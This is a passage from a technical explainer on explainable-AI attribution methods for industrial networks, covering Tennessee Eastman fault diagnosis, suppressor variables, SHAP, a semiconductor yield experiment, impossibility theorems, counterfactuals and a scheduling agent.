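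The same applies to vibration data, where a bearing fault may appear as a repeated frequency and a single reading means little. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) introduced the virtual layer for such data. The layer adds only one step after the ordinary attributions and, according to the paper, also works with attribution methods other than LRP. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) describes two later alternatives. FreqRISE hides random frequencies, so it needs no access to the network's internals, but it takes many samples and often gives noisy results. FLEXtime avoids both problems by learning which frequency bands to keep, but it assumes that the signal's properties stay constant over time, so it can't indicate when a frequency mattered. An engineer has to choose among these forms beforehand, and therefore has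 to guess what kind of flaw to look for.

The feature also has to appear in the images chosen for explanation. If it affects 2% of rejected parts, a person who looks at 20 heatmaps of such parts has a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one example. With 200 heatmaps, the chance is 98%. Grouping the heatmaps makes it manageable to review 200 or even 20,000. The heatmaps should include parts that the system passed, because a feature that hides defects, such as an oil film, would never appear among the rejected parts.

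A suspected feature can be tested by changing it and nothing else, preferably by both removing it and adding it, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they cut the tag from horse images and pasted it onto an image of a car. In a factory, this often means photographing the same parts again under a different lamp, or running stored photographs through a different resizing routine, and counting how many decisions change. The parts should include some known to be defective, because missing a defect is the more serious error. Even if none of 50 decisions changes, the true share of affected parts could still be as high as about 6%.

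## Do the sensors that an explanation highlights point to the cause of a fault?

Changing a suspected feature and counting the changed decisions shows what a network depends on, but not what went wrong in the plant. Even a faithful explanation of a sound network can lead a maintenance crew to a healthy valve, because the highlighted sensor may be reacting to a fault that began elsewhere or may only help the network interpret another sensor's readings. This matters more for sensor readings than for pictures, because a crew can go to the sensor with the highest attribution and start taking equipment apart.

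### How control loops spread a disturbance

The Tennessee Eastman process is a 1993 simulation originally built to compare control strategies, so its controllers respond to disturbances much as those in a real plant do. In a control loop, a controller adjusts a valve or pump whenever a measurement moves away from its target value.

Suppose a reactor's cooling water enters at 35 °C and leaves at 95 °C, and something upstream then warms the supply to 40 °C. Each litre now heats up by 55 degrees instead of 60, so it carries away less heat. The reactor gets hotter, and the controller opens the cooling valve until the flow is about 9% higher, which removes as much heat as before. If heat still passes through the reactor wall as easily as it did, the reactor and outlet temperatures return to their old values. The only lasting change is in the position of the valve, which is working correctly. A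 temperature sensor on the incoming water would show the cause, but the Tennessee Eastman process doesn't have one.

The disturbance can also spread beyond the reactor. Before the valve has compensated, a hotter reactor changes how much gas flows to the separator and back through the compressor, and the control loops there adjust their own valves. Gravanis and colleagues note that the control strategy counters most disturbances at the reactor, because the stability of the whole plant depends on it. Very different faults can therefore affect the same few reactor readings.

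### Two faults in the Tennessee Eastman process

Gravanis and colleagues explained an LSTM (long short-term memory) classifier, a network that processes the readings one time step at a time and carries information forward from earlier steps. They averaged each input's attributions over the first 100 samples after a fault began. The table gives some of their normalised values for fault 11, in which the temperature of the reactor's incoming cooling water fluctuates, and for fault 8, in which the composition of one of the feeds fluctuates.

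| Input | Fault 11, Integrated Gradients | Fault 11, SHAP | Fault 8, Integrated Gradients | Fault 8, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | 4.34 | 5.74 | −0.39 | 0.93 |
| Reactor cooling water, outlet temperature | 2.11 | 0.65 | 6.37 | 1.60 |
| Reactor cooling valve | 5.01 | 4.00 | 1.62 | 0.85 |
| Compressor work | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.18 | 5.04 |
| Separator cooling water, outlet temperature | 0.23 | 0.35 | −0.24 | 2.28 |
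| Stripper temperature | 0.01 | −0.10 | 0.27 | −3.19 |
| Component C in the reactor feed | −0.16 | −0.33 | 0.43 | 0.09 |

For fault 11, the outlet temperature of the cooling water comes third with both methods, after the reactor temperature and the cooling valve. The reactor temperature probably stands out because the supply keeps fluctuating, so the controller never finishes correcting it. (Gravanis and colleagues call this fault random in their list of faults but describe it as a step in their discussion. After a single step, the reactor temperature should settle again, as in the example above.)

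An operator who saw these three inputs highlighted would go to the right part of the plant. But according to Gravanis and colleagues, the same three play a crucial role for the faults that affect the reactor in general, including a sticking cooling valve and a change in heat transfer inside the reactor. Each of these faults needs a different repair, and the operator can't tell which from the highlighted sensors alone. The network's label, "fault 11", does identify the repair, because the network learned it from simulated examples whose cause was known. A real plant will have few labelled examples, if any, of most faults. When a new fault occurs, the label may be wrong or missing, and the operator has to rely on the attributions alone.

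Some faults lie right next to a valve. When the plant loses feed A, both methods highlight the valve for feed A, and when the supply of reactant C loses pressure, they highlight the valve for that feed. In either case, a crew that went to the highlighted valve would be very close to where the fault began.

Fault 8 is harder because it originates in the composition of stream 4, while the plant's composition analysers are on three other streams. Integrated Gradients ranks the outlet temperature of the reactor's cooling water and the cooling valve highest, while SHAP ranks compressor work and the outlet temperature of the separator's cooling water highest. Neither method gives the analysers on the reactor feed, which measure composition directly, a score above 0.43. SHAP's value for the stripper temperature, −3.19, is so far below the rest that this reading probably counted against the diagnosis.

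Gravanis and colleagues suggest that SHAP may be more informative here because the inputs it selects deviate more from normal operation. They expect the largest deviations close to the root cause and expect the control system to absorb the more distant ones. The cooling-water example gives a reason to doubt this rule, since a controller can hold the reading nearest to the fault at its target and shift the deviation to a valve. Gravanis and colleagues also list fault 8 among the faults that affect the reactor indirectly, which fits the inputs selected by Integrated Gradients at least as well as those selected by SHAP.

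The network identifies fault 8 with 99% accuracy, but this doesn't help to choose between the explanations, because all four selected inputs deviate clearly from normal and a network could probably reach the right answer from either pair. Gravanis and colleagues judged the explanations against their own knowledge of the process, which tests plausibility, not faithfulness. To test faithfulness, they could have replaced the highlighted readings with readings from normal operation and recorded whether the network's answer changed.

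### A sensor that says nothing about the fault

Sensors in a plant can be suppressor variables, like the conveyor-belt corner that helped the network correct for the lamp in the housing example. Suppose sensor 1, on a bearing, measures the heat from a fault plus the heat of the hall, while sensor 2, on a wall, measures only the heat of the hall. A network that subtracts the second reading from the first recovers the fault signal exactly.

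With a fault signal of 1 and a hall heat of 3, sensor 1 reads 4, sensor 2 reads 3, and the network outputs the difference, 1. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values, occlusion and the basic LRP rule all give +4 to sensor 1 and −3 to sensor 2. If the network also had fifty inputs that it hardly used, sensor 2 would still rank second by size among all 52. Yet sensor 2 measures the wall, which is no warmer when the bearing is failing than when it is sound, so its reading alone does not indicate a fault. The methods' agreement is not further evidence, because they all reduce to the same calculation for a simple subtraction.

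Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked this out for the case where the disturbances in the two sensors are only partly correlated. If *c* is their correlation and *s₁* and *s₂* are their standard deviations, the best linear classifier uses weights in the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂.

With a correlation of 0.8 and a disturbance three times as large in sensor 1 as in sensor 2, the ratio is −2.4. The gradient then gives the wall sensor more than twice the importance of the bearing sensor, so anyone who looked only at the top-ranked input would check the wall sensor and miss the one on the bearing.

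LIME, counterfactual explanations and several other methods have also been shown to give importance to the suppressor, sensor 2. The deletion test does too, because removing sensor 2 harms the network's output. An explanation that highlights sensor 2 is therefore faithful, and the engineer would find no reason to reject it by testing faithfulness.

Whether this is a flaw in the methods is debatable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes importance as influence on the model from importance as a statistical relation to the target. The −3 is correct in the first sense, and it can help whoever maintains the sensors. If sensor 2 fails and reads 0 on a day without a fault, the output rises from 0 to 3 and sets off a false alarm.

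Haufe and colleagues are more concerned with how people use the attribution. They say a method has the statistical association property if it gives importance only to inputs that are statistically related to the target, and they argue that attributions from methods without it cannot reliably show where to intervene. In the example, air-conditioning the hall would lower both readings by the same amount. The output would stay at 1 and the bearing would keep failing, even though sensor 2 has a large attribution.

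A well-chosen baseline can help, but the suppressor's attribution is zero only if its reading is the same in the baseline and at the alarm. For example, the engineer might use a moment just before the fault as the baseline, when both sensors read 3. If the hall is equally warm at the alarm, the readings are 4 and 3, and the attributions are +1 and 0. If the hall has warmed from 3 to 5, the readings are 6 and 5, and the attributions are +3 and −2.

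Another remedy is to use plant records to compute the covariance between each sensor's reading and the network's output. In the example, the output follows the fault and not the hall over many days, so its covariance with sensor 2 is zero. Wilming and colleagues found that this method and a few others that use the statistics of the data gave the suppressor exactly zero importance. But they studied a linear problem with two inputs, and they don't expect real suppressors to be perfectly unrelated to the target.

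Checking sensors one at a time also misses causes that act only in combination. Suppose a pump fails when exactly one of two valves is open, and each valve is open half the time, independently of the other. Each valve is then open in half of the failures and half of the normal periods, so neither is related to the failure on its own, although together they determine it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) uses a similar interaction to show that measures of single inputs can assign zero importance to inputs that matter. An input that passes the check may still be an effect of the fault rather than its cause. The cooling valve in the Tennessee Eastman process varies with the fault, but opening or closing it won't cool the incoming water.

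### Correlated sensors in SHAP

As with the sealed vessel, SHAP values depend on whether the software breaks or keeps the correlations between sensors when it fills in missing readings. In the bearing example, this choice changes the sign of an attribution. Suppose there is a fault half the time and the hall heat is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 equally often. The average output is then 0.5, so when the output is 1, SHAP divides the remaining 0.5 between the two sensors.

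| Version of SHAP | Sensor 1 (reads 4) | Sensor 2 (reads 3) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations broken | +1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Correlations kept | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.5 |

In the first version, each sensor's score is its reading minus its average (2.5 for sensor 1 and 2 for sensor 2), multiplied by its weight in the network. Sensor 2 lowers the output because the network subtracts its reading.

The second version credits each reading for how much it reveals about the output. A reading of 4 from sensor 1 could mean a fault with a hall heat of 3 or no fault with a hall heat of 4. These are equally likely, so the expected output stays at 0.5. A reading of 3 from sensor 2 also leaves it at 0.5. Only the two readings together reveal the output, so each gets half of the credit.

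Statisticians call this pattern collider bias. The fault and the hall heat are independent, but both affect sensor 1, so once its reading is known, the hall heat carries information about the fault. *cc-Shapley* treats suppressor variables and collider bias as two aspects of the same phenomenon and argues, in its full title, that measuring the importance of several inputs together "needs causal context".

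Wilming and colleagues found that SHAP gives importance to a suppressor whether it keeps or breaks the correlations between inputs. They also report that SHAP's inventors proposed keeping the correlations but broke them in practice to save computing time. Neither version suits every purpose. Breaking the correlations suits an engineer who wants to know how the network would react if one sensor drifted while the others stayed the same. Keeping them suits an operator who wants to know which readings were most informative about the network's answer, given how this plant normally runs. Predicting the effect of a change to the plant itself requires knowing which variables drive which, and neither version provides that information.

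Control loops cause problems whether SHAP breaks or keeps the correlations between sensors. Breaking them creates states that the controller would never allow for long, such as an overheating reactor with a nearly closed cooling valve. Kotriwala and colleagues warn that changing every point of a signal separately produces unrealistic or even infeasible samples, with unclear consequences for the attributions. Keeping the correlations avoids such states but spreads the attribution over every variable that the loop changes. Gravanis and colleagues give only the general formula for SHAP, which fits both versions, so it is hard to tell which one they used.

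### A semiconductor line that tested the candidates

*Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel, 2022) provides the best industrial evidence that attributions can lead to causes. The researchers worked with Hitachi ABB Power Grids, which makes transistor chips in Lenzburg, Switzerland, in 200 processing steps. Their data covered 1,197 production batches, with 3,614 parameters recorded for each. The outcome was the yield, the share of chips that pass the final electrical test, rescaled so that the worst batch gets 0 and the best 100. The average was 82.1.

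Their model used gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. They had also tried a deep network, but its average error on batches held back for testing was slightly higher, at 6.7 points against 6.2. SHAP works with both kinds of model, so their use of it is still relevant to networks.

Senoner and colleagues averaged the absolute SHAP values of each parameter over all batches and added up these averages for each processing step. For 159 of the 200 steps, the total was negligible. Step 25, which implants impurities into the silicon, had the highest total at 4.18, followed by step 166, an etching step, at 2.30. The parameters for these steps were measurements that nobody could set directly. The engineers suggested that the measurements might depend on which machine had processed the batch, so the researchers averaged the SHAP values for each machine and selected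 the best machine for each step.

Held-back batches that had gone through both selected machines had a yield 22.7 points higher than the others. The batches also differed in other ways, so Senoner and colleagues didn't accept this as proof. They had Hitachi ABB split a new batch of 24 wafers into four groups of six and process the groups identically except at the two steps.

| Group | Machine for implantation | Machine for etching | Yield (rescaled) |
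|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lowest SHAP average | Lowest SHAP average | 38.2 |
| 2 | Selected | Lowest SHAP average | 50.6 |
| 3 | Lowest SHAP average | Selected | 85.7 |
| 4 | Selected | Selected | 86.0 |

The experiment confirms that the choice of machine affects the yield. The 47.8-point gain between groups 1 and 4 compares the worst machines with the best, so it overstates the improvement the company could expect. The two changes reduced the yield loss by 21.7% compared with the historical average.

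The attributions were much less reliable about the size of each effect. According to the SHAP averages for the machines, either change should have gained 15 or 16 points. In the experiment, changing the implantation machine alone gained 12.4 points and changing the etching machine alone gained 47.5. With the better etching machine in place, the better implantation machine added only 0.3 points. Senoner and colleagues explain that SHAP ranked the implantation step first because the bad implantation machines had processed more batches than the bad etching machines, and so accounted for more of the variation in the data. A step can therefore rank high because its problem is common or because it is severe, and an engineer who can make only one change needs to know which.

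The experiment used a single batch with six wafers in each group, so the exact figures may not carry over to other batches. But experts at the company suggested that the bad implantation machines shed particles and that one type of etching machine scratched the wafers at four positions while loading them, which would explain the findings. SHAP narrowed 200 steps to two, which made an experiment practical, but it did not identify the particles or the scratches. A simpler linear method found only a parameter in the implantation step and assigned no influence to the etching step.

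Hitachi ABB then applied the procedure to another product and changed two etching steps. The yield loss was 51.3% lower in July–August 2020 than in February–June 2020. There was no control group, so other changes in the factory may have contributed.

The production line was an easier case than the Tennessee Eastman process in one respect, because its machines recorded all the parameters before the final test. A low yield therefore couldn't have caused an unusual reading, whereas in the Tennessee Eastman process a control loop moves its valve because of the fault. But a problem at an earlier step could still affect both a later reading and the yield. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that their model relies on correlations and cannot guarantee causality. The model also can't find a cause that never varies. If an oven always runs at the same wrong temperature, the data contain no batches made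 at the right one, so the model assigns the temperature no importance.

### Defects along a wafer's route

Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues (2025) object in *Wafer Defect Root Cause Analysis with Partial Trajectory Regression* that Shapley values ignore the order of the processing steps and depend on an arbitrary baseline. They studied 787 wafers from a research factory in Albany, New York. Each wafer had gone through hundreds of steps, and the number of steps varied between wafers. Their model predicts the density of defects from the steps completed so far, and the score for a step is the prediction after it minus the prediction before it. If the predicted density rises from 10 after step 40 to 14 after step 41, step 41 gets a score of 4.

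Two of the researchers later identified a bias in this method. In *Cross-Process Defect Attribution Using Potential Loss Analysis* (Idé and Miyaguchi, 2025), they point out that predicting from an unfinished route amounts to setting the numbers that describe all later steps to zero. Zero has no particular meaning for these numbers, so the arbitrary baseline had returned in another form. Their new method assumes instead that the rest of the route goes as well as possible. If F(z) is the lowest defect density that a wafer in state z can still reach, the score for step *k* is

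F(state after step k) − F(state before step k),

which is the harm that the best possible continuation can no longer undo. The score is never negative, because completing a particular step can at most preserve the best result that was possible before it.

The correlation between predicted and measured defect density was 0.87, compared with 0.61 for the linear version of the earlier method. For individual wafers, both methods found sudden jumps in the scores at steps with unusually long waits at certain tools, and engineers already suspected these waits of causing the defects. This agreement is encouraging but weaker evidence than it appears, because the design of both models favors large scores for long waits. Both multiply the numbers describing a step by log₁₀(1 + t), where t is the wait, so a wait of 99 units counts twice as much as a wait of 9.

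The scores in both studies compare a model's predictions for a wafer with and without a given step, although the studies describe these predictions as the wafer's outcomes. The model was trained on wafers from routine production. If long waits occurred mainly when a tool had broken down, the breakdown could have caused the defects, and the records might look much the same as if the waits had caused them. Neither study reports shortening the waits to see whether the defects decreased.

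### From a candidate to a cause

In all these cases, attributions suggest possible causes, and an intervention is needed to confirm the cause. Using attributions first is useful when there are too many possibilities to test. Idé and Miyaguchi note that varying the parameters systematically is often impractical because a processing route has so many of them, whereas Senoner and colleagues needed only four groups of wafers once SHAP had narrowed the candidates to two steps.

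The possible causes considered should include conditions that no sensor records, since a highlighted sensor may only be reacting to one of them. Suppose an explanation highlights the reactor temperature and the cooling valve after an alarm. The valve may be sticking, the incoming water may be too warm, or deposits may be slowing heat transfer. A process engineer can have the controller move the valve slightly and check whether the flow changes with it. If it does, the valve is probably not sticking, and she can measure the temperature of the supply pipe. If the water is warm, switching to another supply should bring the valve back to its usual position within a predictable time. If the valve stays where it is, warm water was not the whole cause, and she can test the heat transfer next.

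If an intervention is too dangerous or expensive to try on a running plant, engineers can test it in a simulation that reproduces the relevant part of the plant, or wait for a planned shutdown. Until they have done so, the maintenance log should record the highlighted sensor as a suspicion, because staff who later label data for the next network may otherwise treat the entry as a confirmed diagnosis.

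## Does explaining one decision tell how the network will behave on other inputs?

After repairing a fault, the plant still has to decide how far to trust the network's next alarm. An operator may ask whether the explained alarm would have sounded if the vessel had been five degrees cooler, and a manager may ask how well the network would work on a second production line. The explanation doesn't cover those inputs. Most attributions compare the network's output at one input with its output at a baseline, and its outputs at all other inputs could be very different without changing that comparison.

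### Two networks with the same attribution

Suppose networks A and B each read a single temperature *t*, on a scale where 0 stands for 80 °C, the normal state, and 1 stands for 100 °C, the current reading. An alarm sounds when the output exceeds 0.95. The networks compute

A(t) = t and B(t) = 1.75 × max(0, t) − 3.75 × max(0, t − 0.8).

| Temperature | *t* | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|
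| 80 °C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95 °C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.31 |
| 96 °C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| 100 °C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 101 °C | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.90 |

With the normal state as the baseline, any complete method gives temperature an attribution of 1 in both networks, because temperature is the only input and the attributions must add up to the difference between a network's output for the explained input and its output at the baseline. Integrated Gradients, for example, averages B's slope of 1.75 over the first 80% of the path from the baseline and its slope of −2 over the remaining 20%, which gives 0.8 × 1.75 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.

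An operator would therefore see the same explanation for both alarms. But if the vessel warms by one more degree, A's output rises and B's falls to 0.90, so B's alarm stops even though the vessel is hotter. Cooling the vessel by five degrees stops A's alarm and raises B's output to 1.31.

The plain gradient does distinguish the two networks, since it is 1 for A and −2 for B at the current reading. It gives the right answer for one more degree but can be badly wrong for larger changes. At 85 °C, extending B's current slope in a straight line gives an output of 2.5, whereas the actual output is 0.44.

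### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that this problem affects a whole family of methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linearity is Shapley's additivity axiom extended to weighted sums of functions. The result also requires the set of possible networks to be moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet (B needs only two neurons). Under these assumptions, using such a method to infer how a network behaves may be no better than random guessing.

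Here, "random guessing" means that a rule's probabilities of being right about A and about B add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. An engineer might use a rule that turns an attribution into an answer to the question "Does a little more heat raise the output?" If the rule answers "yes" to an attribution of 1 with probability *p*, it is right about A with probability *p* and right about B with probability 1 − *p*. So if the rule is always right about A, it is always wrong about B.

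The same problem arises in networks with many inputs. If *f* is any large network that reads the temperature among many other things, we can add the function g(t) = B(t) − A(t), which is 0 at the baseline and at the current reading. By linearity, the attributions for *f* + *g* are those for *f* plus those for *g*. The attributions for *g* must add up to 0, so a method that assigns 0 to irrelevant inputs, such as Integrated Gradients, must also assign 0 to temperature. *f* and *f* + *g* therefore get identical attributions for every input, although their slopes in temperature at the current reading differ by 3. Moving the peak of *g* closer to the reading can make this difference as large as we like.

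The assumptions also show when an attribution does carry information about other inputs. If the engineer knows that the output can only rise with temperature, perhaps because the developers built the network that way, she can rule out B. If she knows that the network is a single weighted sum, she can calculate the slope exactly from an attribution of 1. A baseline very close to the reading also helps. With a baseline of 99.8 °C, the attribution is 0.01 for A and −0.02 for B, so the signs now show whether a small rise in temperature increases or decreases each output. But an attribution of −0.02 no longer explains why B's output is 1 and not 0.

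The theorems limit what anyone can conclude from the output of a method such as Integrated Gradients, which satisfies both completeness and linearity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* wrongly summarises them as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves something closer to that for rankings of inputs that move together. If two thermometers always agree, one training run may produce a network that relies on the first, and the next run a network that relies on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each network must then change between them, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them. Averaging over many networks produces a stable ranking in which the thermometers tie, but it no longer indicates which one the installed network uses. Even a correct explanation of one network's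 decision may therefore not apply after retraining.

A worst-case theorem doesn't establish how often real models behave like B. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) provides some evidence from models that make decisions about people, who may want to know what they could change to get a different decision. SHAP and LIME failed to highlight the features whose change would have altered the outcome, and they didn't show how far or in which direction a feature had to change. In one experiment, 48.1% of the SHAP explanations highlighted monthly income without indicating whether it had to rise or fall. LIME is not a complete method in general, so a method that falls outside the theorems' assumptions may still not give a useful answer.

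*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* objects to what it calls "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should use these methods until researchers have settled exactly what they measure. It accepts many of the criticisms but treats them mostly as guidance for research. That seems reasonable when an attribution only suggests where to look next, as SHAP did on the semiconductor line. The defence is weaker when an engineer wants to know what the network does at 101 °C, because she can run the network at that temperature.

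### Running the network on the inputs in question

Bilodeau and colleagues propose the same remedy. They advise people to define concretely what they want to know, and point out that running the model repeatedly can then be a better way to find out than many complicated attribution methods.

For the alarm networks, one could ask whether the output ever falls when the temperature rises by up to two degrees and nothing else changes. Twenty runs at steps of 0.1 degrees distinguish A from B, and take a tenth of a second if each run takes 5 milliseconds. Attributions at twenty readings would also distinguish them, but only because an attribution for a single input from this baseline equals the output.

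The spacing of the runs matters. Someone who tested B only at 80, 90 and 100 °C would get outputs of 0, 0.88 and 1.00 and conclude that the output rises steadily. The number of inputs matters even more. For the 53 inputs of the Tennessee Eastman process, trying ten values of each input separately takes 530 runs, or less than three seconds. Trying every combination of ten values for each pair of inputs takes 137,800 runs, or about eleven and a half minutes. Trying every combination for all 53 inputs would take 10⁵³ runs. Nobody can test them all, so an engineer has to choose the changes that matter to the plant, such as a hotter supply, a new product or a failed sensor.

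### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the network's output, for instance "the alarm would not have sounded at 99 °C". Software finds it by searching. In a common version, it looks for a new input x′ that makes

distance(x, x′)² + λ × (f(x′) − target)²

as small as possible. The first term keeps the change small, the second penalises outputs that miss the target, and λ sets the balance between them. The software starts at the actual input, uses the gradient to find a direction that reduces the total, takes a small step and repeats. If the result is still too far from the target, it raises λ and continues. Without access to the weights, it can try many changes and keep the best.

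The alarm unit with two sensors, f(t, p) = max(0, 2t + p − 1), outputs 2 when temperature and pressure are both 1. Suppose its alarm stops when the output falls to 1. The search ends at an output of 1.17 with λ = 1 and 1.02 with λ = 10, and with larger values of λ it approaches a temperature of 0.6 and a pressure of 0.8. But every point where 2t + p = 2 stops the alarm, so there are infinitely many answers, and the one the software returns depends on how it measures the size of a change.

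| What the search looks for | Temperature | Pressure | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest straight-line distance | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Smallest sum of the changes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 |
| A change in pressure only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1 |
| Nearest state with pressure equal to temperature | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

If the unit is attached to the sealed vessel in which pressure always follows temperature, only the last row describes a state the vessel can reach. The first three rows are correct about the unit, but an operator can't use them because it's impossible to cool the vessel to 0.5 and keep the pressure at 1. Developers can restrict the search to settings an operator controls, or to states that resemble the plant's records. A process simulator is better still, because it calculates how all the other readings change when one valve moves.

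For network B, the nearest counterfactual is 100.5 °C, half a degree hotter than the actual reading. The alarm would also have stopped at 90.9 °C, but a search that follows the gradient won't find this, because cooling the vessel raises the output at first. A counterfactual only identifies a change that would alter the network's answer, so heating the overheated vessel would silence the alarm without fixing whatever is wrong in the plant. The counterfactual is still very useful to an engineer, because it shows that B stops warning when the danger grows.

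Counterfactuals can also be unstable. At 95 °C, the nearest change that silences B is to cool the vessel by 4.1 degrees, but at 96 °C it is to heat the vessel by 4.5 degrees. Both answers are right, but an operator who saw the advice reverse after a change of one degree would probably stop reading it. Showing several counterfactuals at once would avoid this.

In photographs, an unrestricted search often finds a faint, unrecognizable pattern over the whole picture that flips the score. Developers therefore often have a second network generate a realistic picture, such as the same housing without its scratch. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which deals with medical images, warns that such pictures are rarely perfect. Subtracting the generated picture from the original marks every difference, including accidental ones, whether or not it influenced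 the output. The paper recommends using the generated picture as the baseline for a method such as Integrated Gradients.

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) makes a similar proposal for SHAP and stresses that users need to see the baseline to interpret the values. For example, temperature gets an attribution of 0.05 in both alarm networks when each network's nearest counterfactual is the baseline. Only the counterfactuals, 99 °C for A and 100.5 °C for B, show that the two networks respond to heat in opposite ways.

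### A scheduling agent and two hypotheses

Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI*, used another approach to study a network's behaviour across many decisions. They studied a production line at a large German manufacturer of household appliances. One station makes eight types of semi-finished product, which are held in a buffer with limited space until four final-assembly stations complete them. A network trained by reinforcement learning, called the agent, chooses which product the first station makes next, in lots of 50. If the buffer runs out of a product, a final-assembly station stands idle, but changing products often at the first station requires more setup.

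For each product, the agent receives the demand for the next 24 hours and for the rest of the planning period (after subtracting what the buffer can cover), the time the buffer will last, and whether the station made this product last. It also receives the overall fill level of the buffer. The reward used in training penalises three things: setup effort, any product whose buffer would last less than 30 minutes, and what Fischer and colleagues call criticality,

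criticality = demand for the next 24 hours / time the buffer will last.

They complain that explanations in this field are seldom falsifiable. Someone produces a plot and finds a story that fits it, but no result would have counted against the story. They therefore adapted an existing workflow for explanations in business and added several steps. The analysts first obtain the network's weights. Before computing any attributions, they write down what these should look like, based on the reward, knowledge of the factory and simple statistics of the data. They then choose the explanation methods and compare the results with the hypotheses.

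If the attributions match the hypotheses, the hypotheses serve as the explanation for production planners, since they are in plain language. If the attributions don't match the hypotheses but fit the rest of the data, the analysts revise the hypotheses and test them again, preferably on new data. If the attributions also contradict what people know about the factory, the analysts check the explanation method and try another. If the mismatch remains, they suspect the agent and call in its developers.

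Fischer and colleagues had two hypotheses. The criticality hypothesis is that high demand and a short-lived buffer for a product favour making it, unless another product is more urgent. The setup hypothesis is that having just made a product favours making it again. One recorded decision illustrates the criticality hypothesis. The agent had just made product 5, which had no uncovered demand for the next 24 hours. It switched to product 8, which had a scaled demand of 0.191 and a scaled buffer time of 0.174, giving a criticality of 1.10.

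They tested the hypotheses on 103 decisions from realistic synthetic data, in which the agent made only products 1, 5, 7 and 8. They used gradient times input and DeepSHAP, which approximates SHAP values by passing differences from a background sample back through the network's layers. DeepSHAP matched both hypotheses for products 1, 5 and 8, and partly for product 7, which the agent rarely made. Gradient times input matched both hypotheses for products 1 and 5, but only weakly supported the criticality hypothesis for products 7 and 8. For product 5, the largest gradient times input values were −0.17 for its own buffer time, 0.12 for product 8's buffer time and 0.10 for having just made product 5. In a second week, when the agent made only products 4 and 5, DeepSHAP matched the hypotheses again, while gradient times input gave contradictory results.

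Writing the expectations down first is better than finding an explanation afterwards, but the two hypotheses together are hard to refute. If the agent keeps making a product whose buffer is full, its choice can be explained as saving setup effort, and if it switches, as avoiding criticality. DeepSHAP also indicated that high demand for product 1 favours making product 8. Fischer and colleagues admitted that this might seem unintuitive and suggested that product 8 was more urgent at the time. They had also derived the hypotheses partly from the same 103 decisions, so the second week is the better test.

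The comparison also tests plausibility, and Fischer and colleagues state that they didn't assess faithfulness. They also had to rebuild the network to make it work with the explanation software, and the copy disagreed with the original in five cases. Agreement between two attribution methods wouldn't have shown faithfulness either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared several methods with the effects of directly changing features inside a language model, and found that how well the methods agreed with one another did not indicate how well they agreed with those effects. Attributions for single cases had some advantage in showing the direction of an effect, but averaging removed it. The gradient-times-input values for the scheduling agent are single summary numbers for each input and product.

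The attributions also reveal little about situations that didn't occur. In the first week, the uncovered 24-hour demand for product 4 stayed at zero. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by this zero, so it gave that demand an attribution of 0 in every decision. DeepSHAP would also give 0 if its background sample came from that week. In the second week the agent made product 4, although a planner might have concluded from the zeros that it ignores orders for that product.

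Fischer and colleagues decided against counterfactual explanations because they wanted to tell planners why the agent made its actual choices. They also mention that counterfactuals can be difficult to use when there are very many possible states. But changing the inputs would test a hypothesis more strictly than attributions do. The analysts could take the decision in which the agent switched to product 8 and lengthen that product's buffer time in twenty steps, recalculating the demand each time because it depends on the buffer. If the criticality hypothesis is correct, the agent will stop choosing product 8 at some point and not return to it as the buffer grows further, so even one return would count against the hypothesis.

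Repeating this for all 103 decisions would take 2,060 runs, or about ten seconds at 5 milliseconds each. The runs would show how the agent's next choice depends on the buffer, but each choice also changes the buffers for later choices. The analysts would have to simulate the rest of the week to find out whether a different choice would have prevented idle time on Friday.

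## Can methods that look inside a network show what it has learned?

An engineer who tests a network by changing its input has to think of the changes first. A heatmap helps her only to a limited extent, because a bright patch it marks on a weld could be a crack or a reflection. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, consider it a fundamental problem that heatmaps show where a model has found something but not what it has found.

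To find out what a network has learned, researchers examine its activations, the values it computes between input and output. A unit is one of these values or, in a convolutional network, a whole feature map. Concept methods try to match activations with concepts, which are patterns that people have a name for, such as "crack" or "reflection".

### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). An engineer who wants to know whether scratches matter to a network collects pictures of scratches and a set of random pictures. Software runs both sets through the network, records the activations of one layer, and finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets. The concept activation vector *v* is the direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards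 the scratches. For a picture *x* with activations *a*, the sensitivity to the concept is

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v,

where *h* is the part of the network that comes after the layer. It measures how fast the score rises when the activations move slightly towards "scratch". The TCAV score is the share of pictures in a class, such as all rejected housings, for which S is positive.

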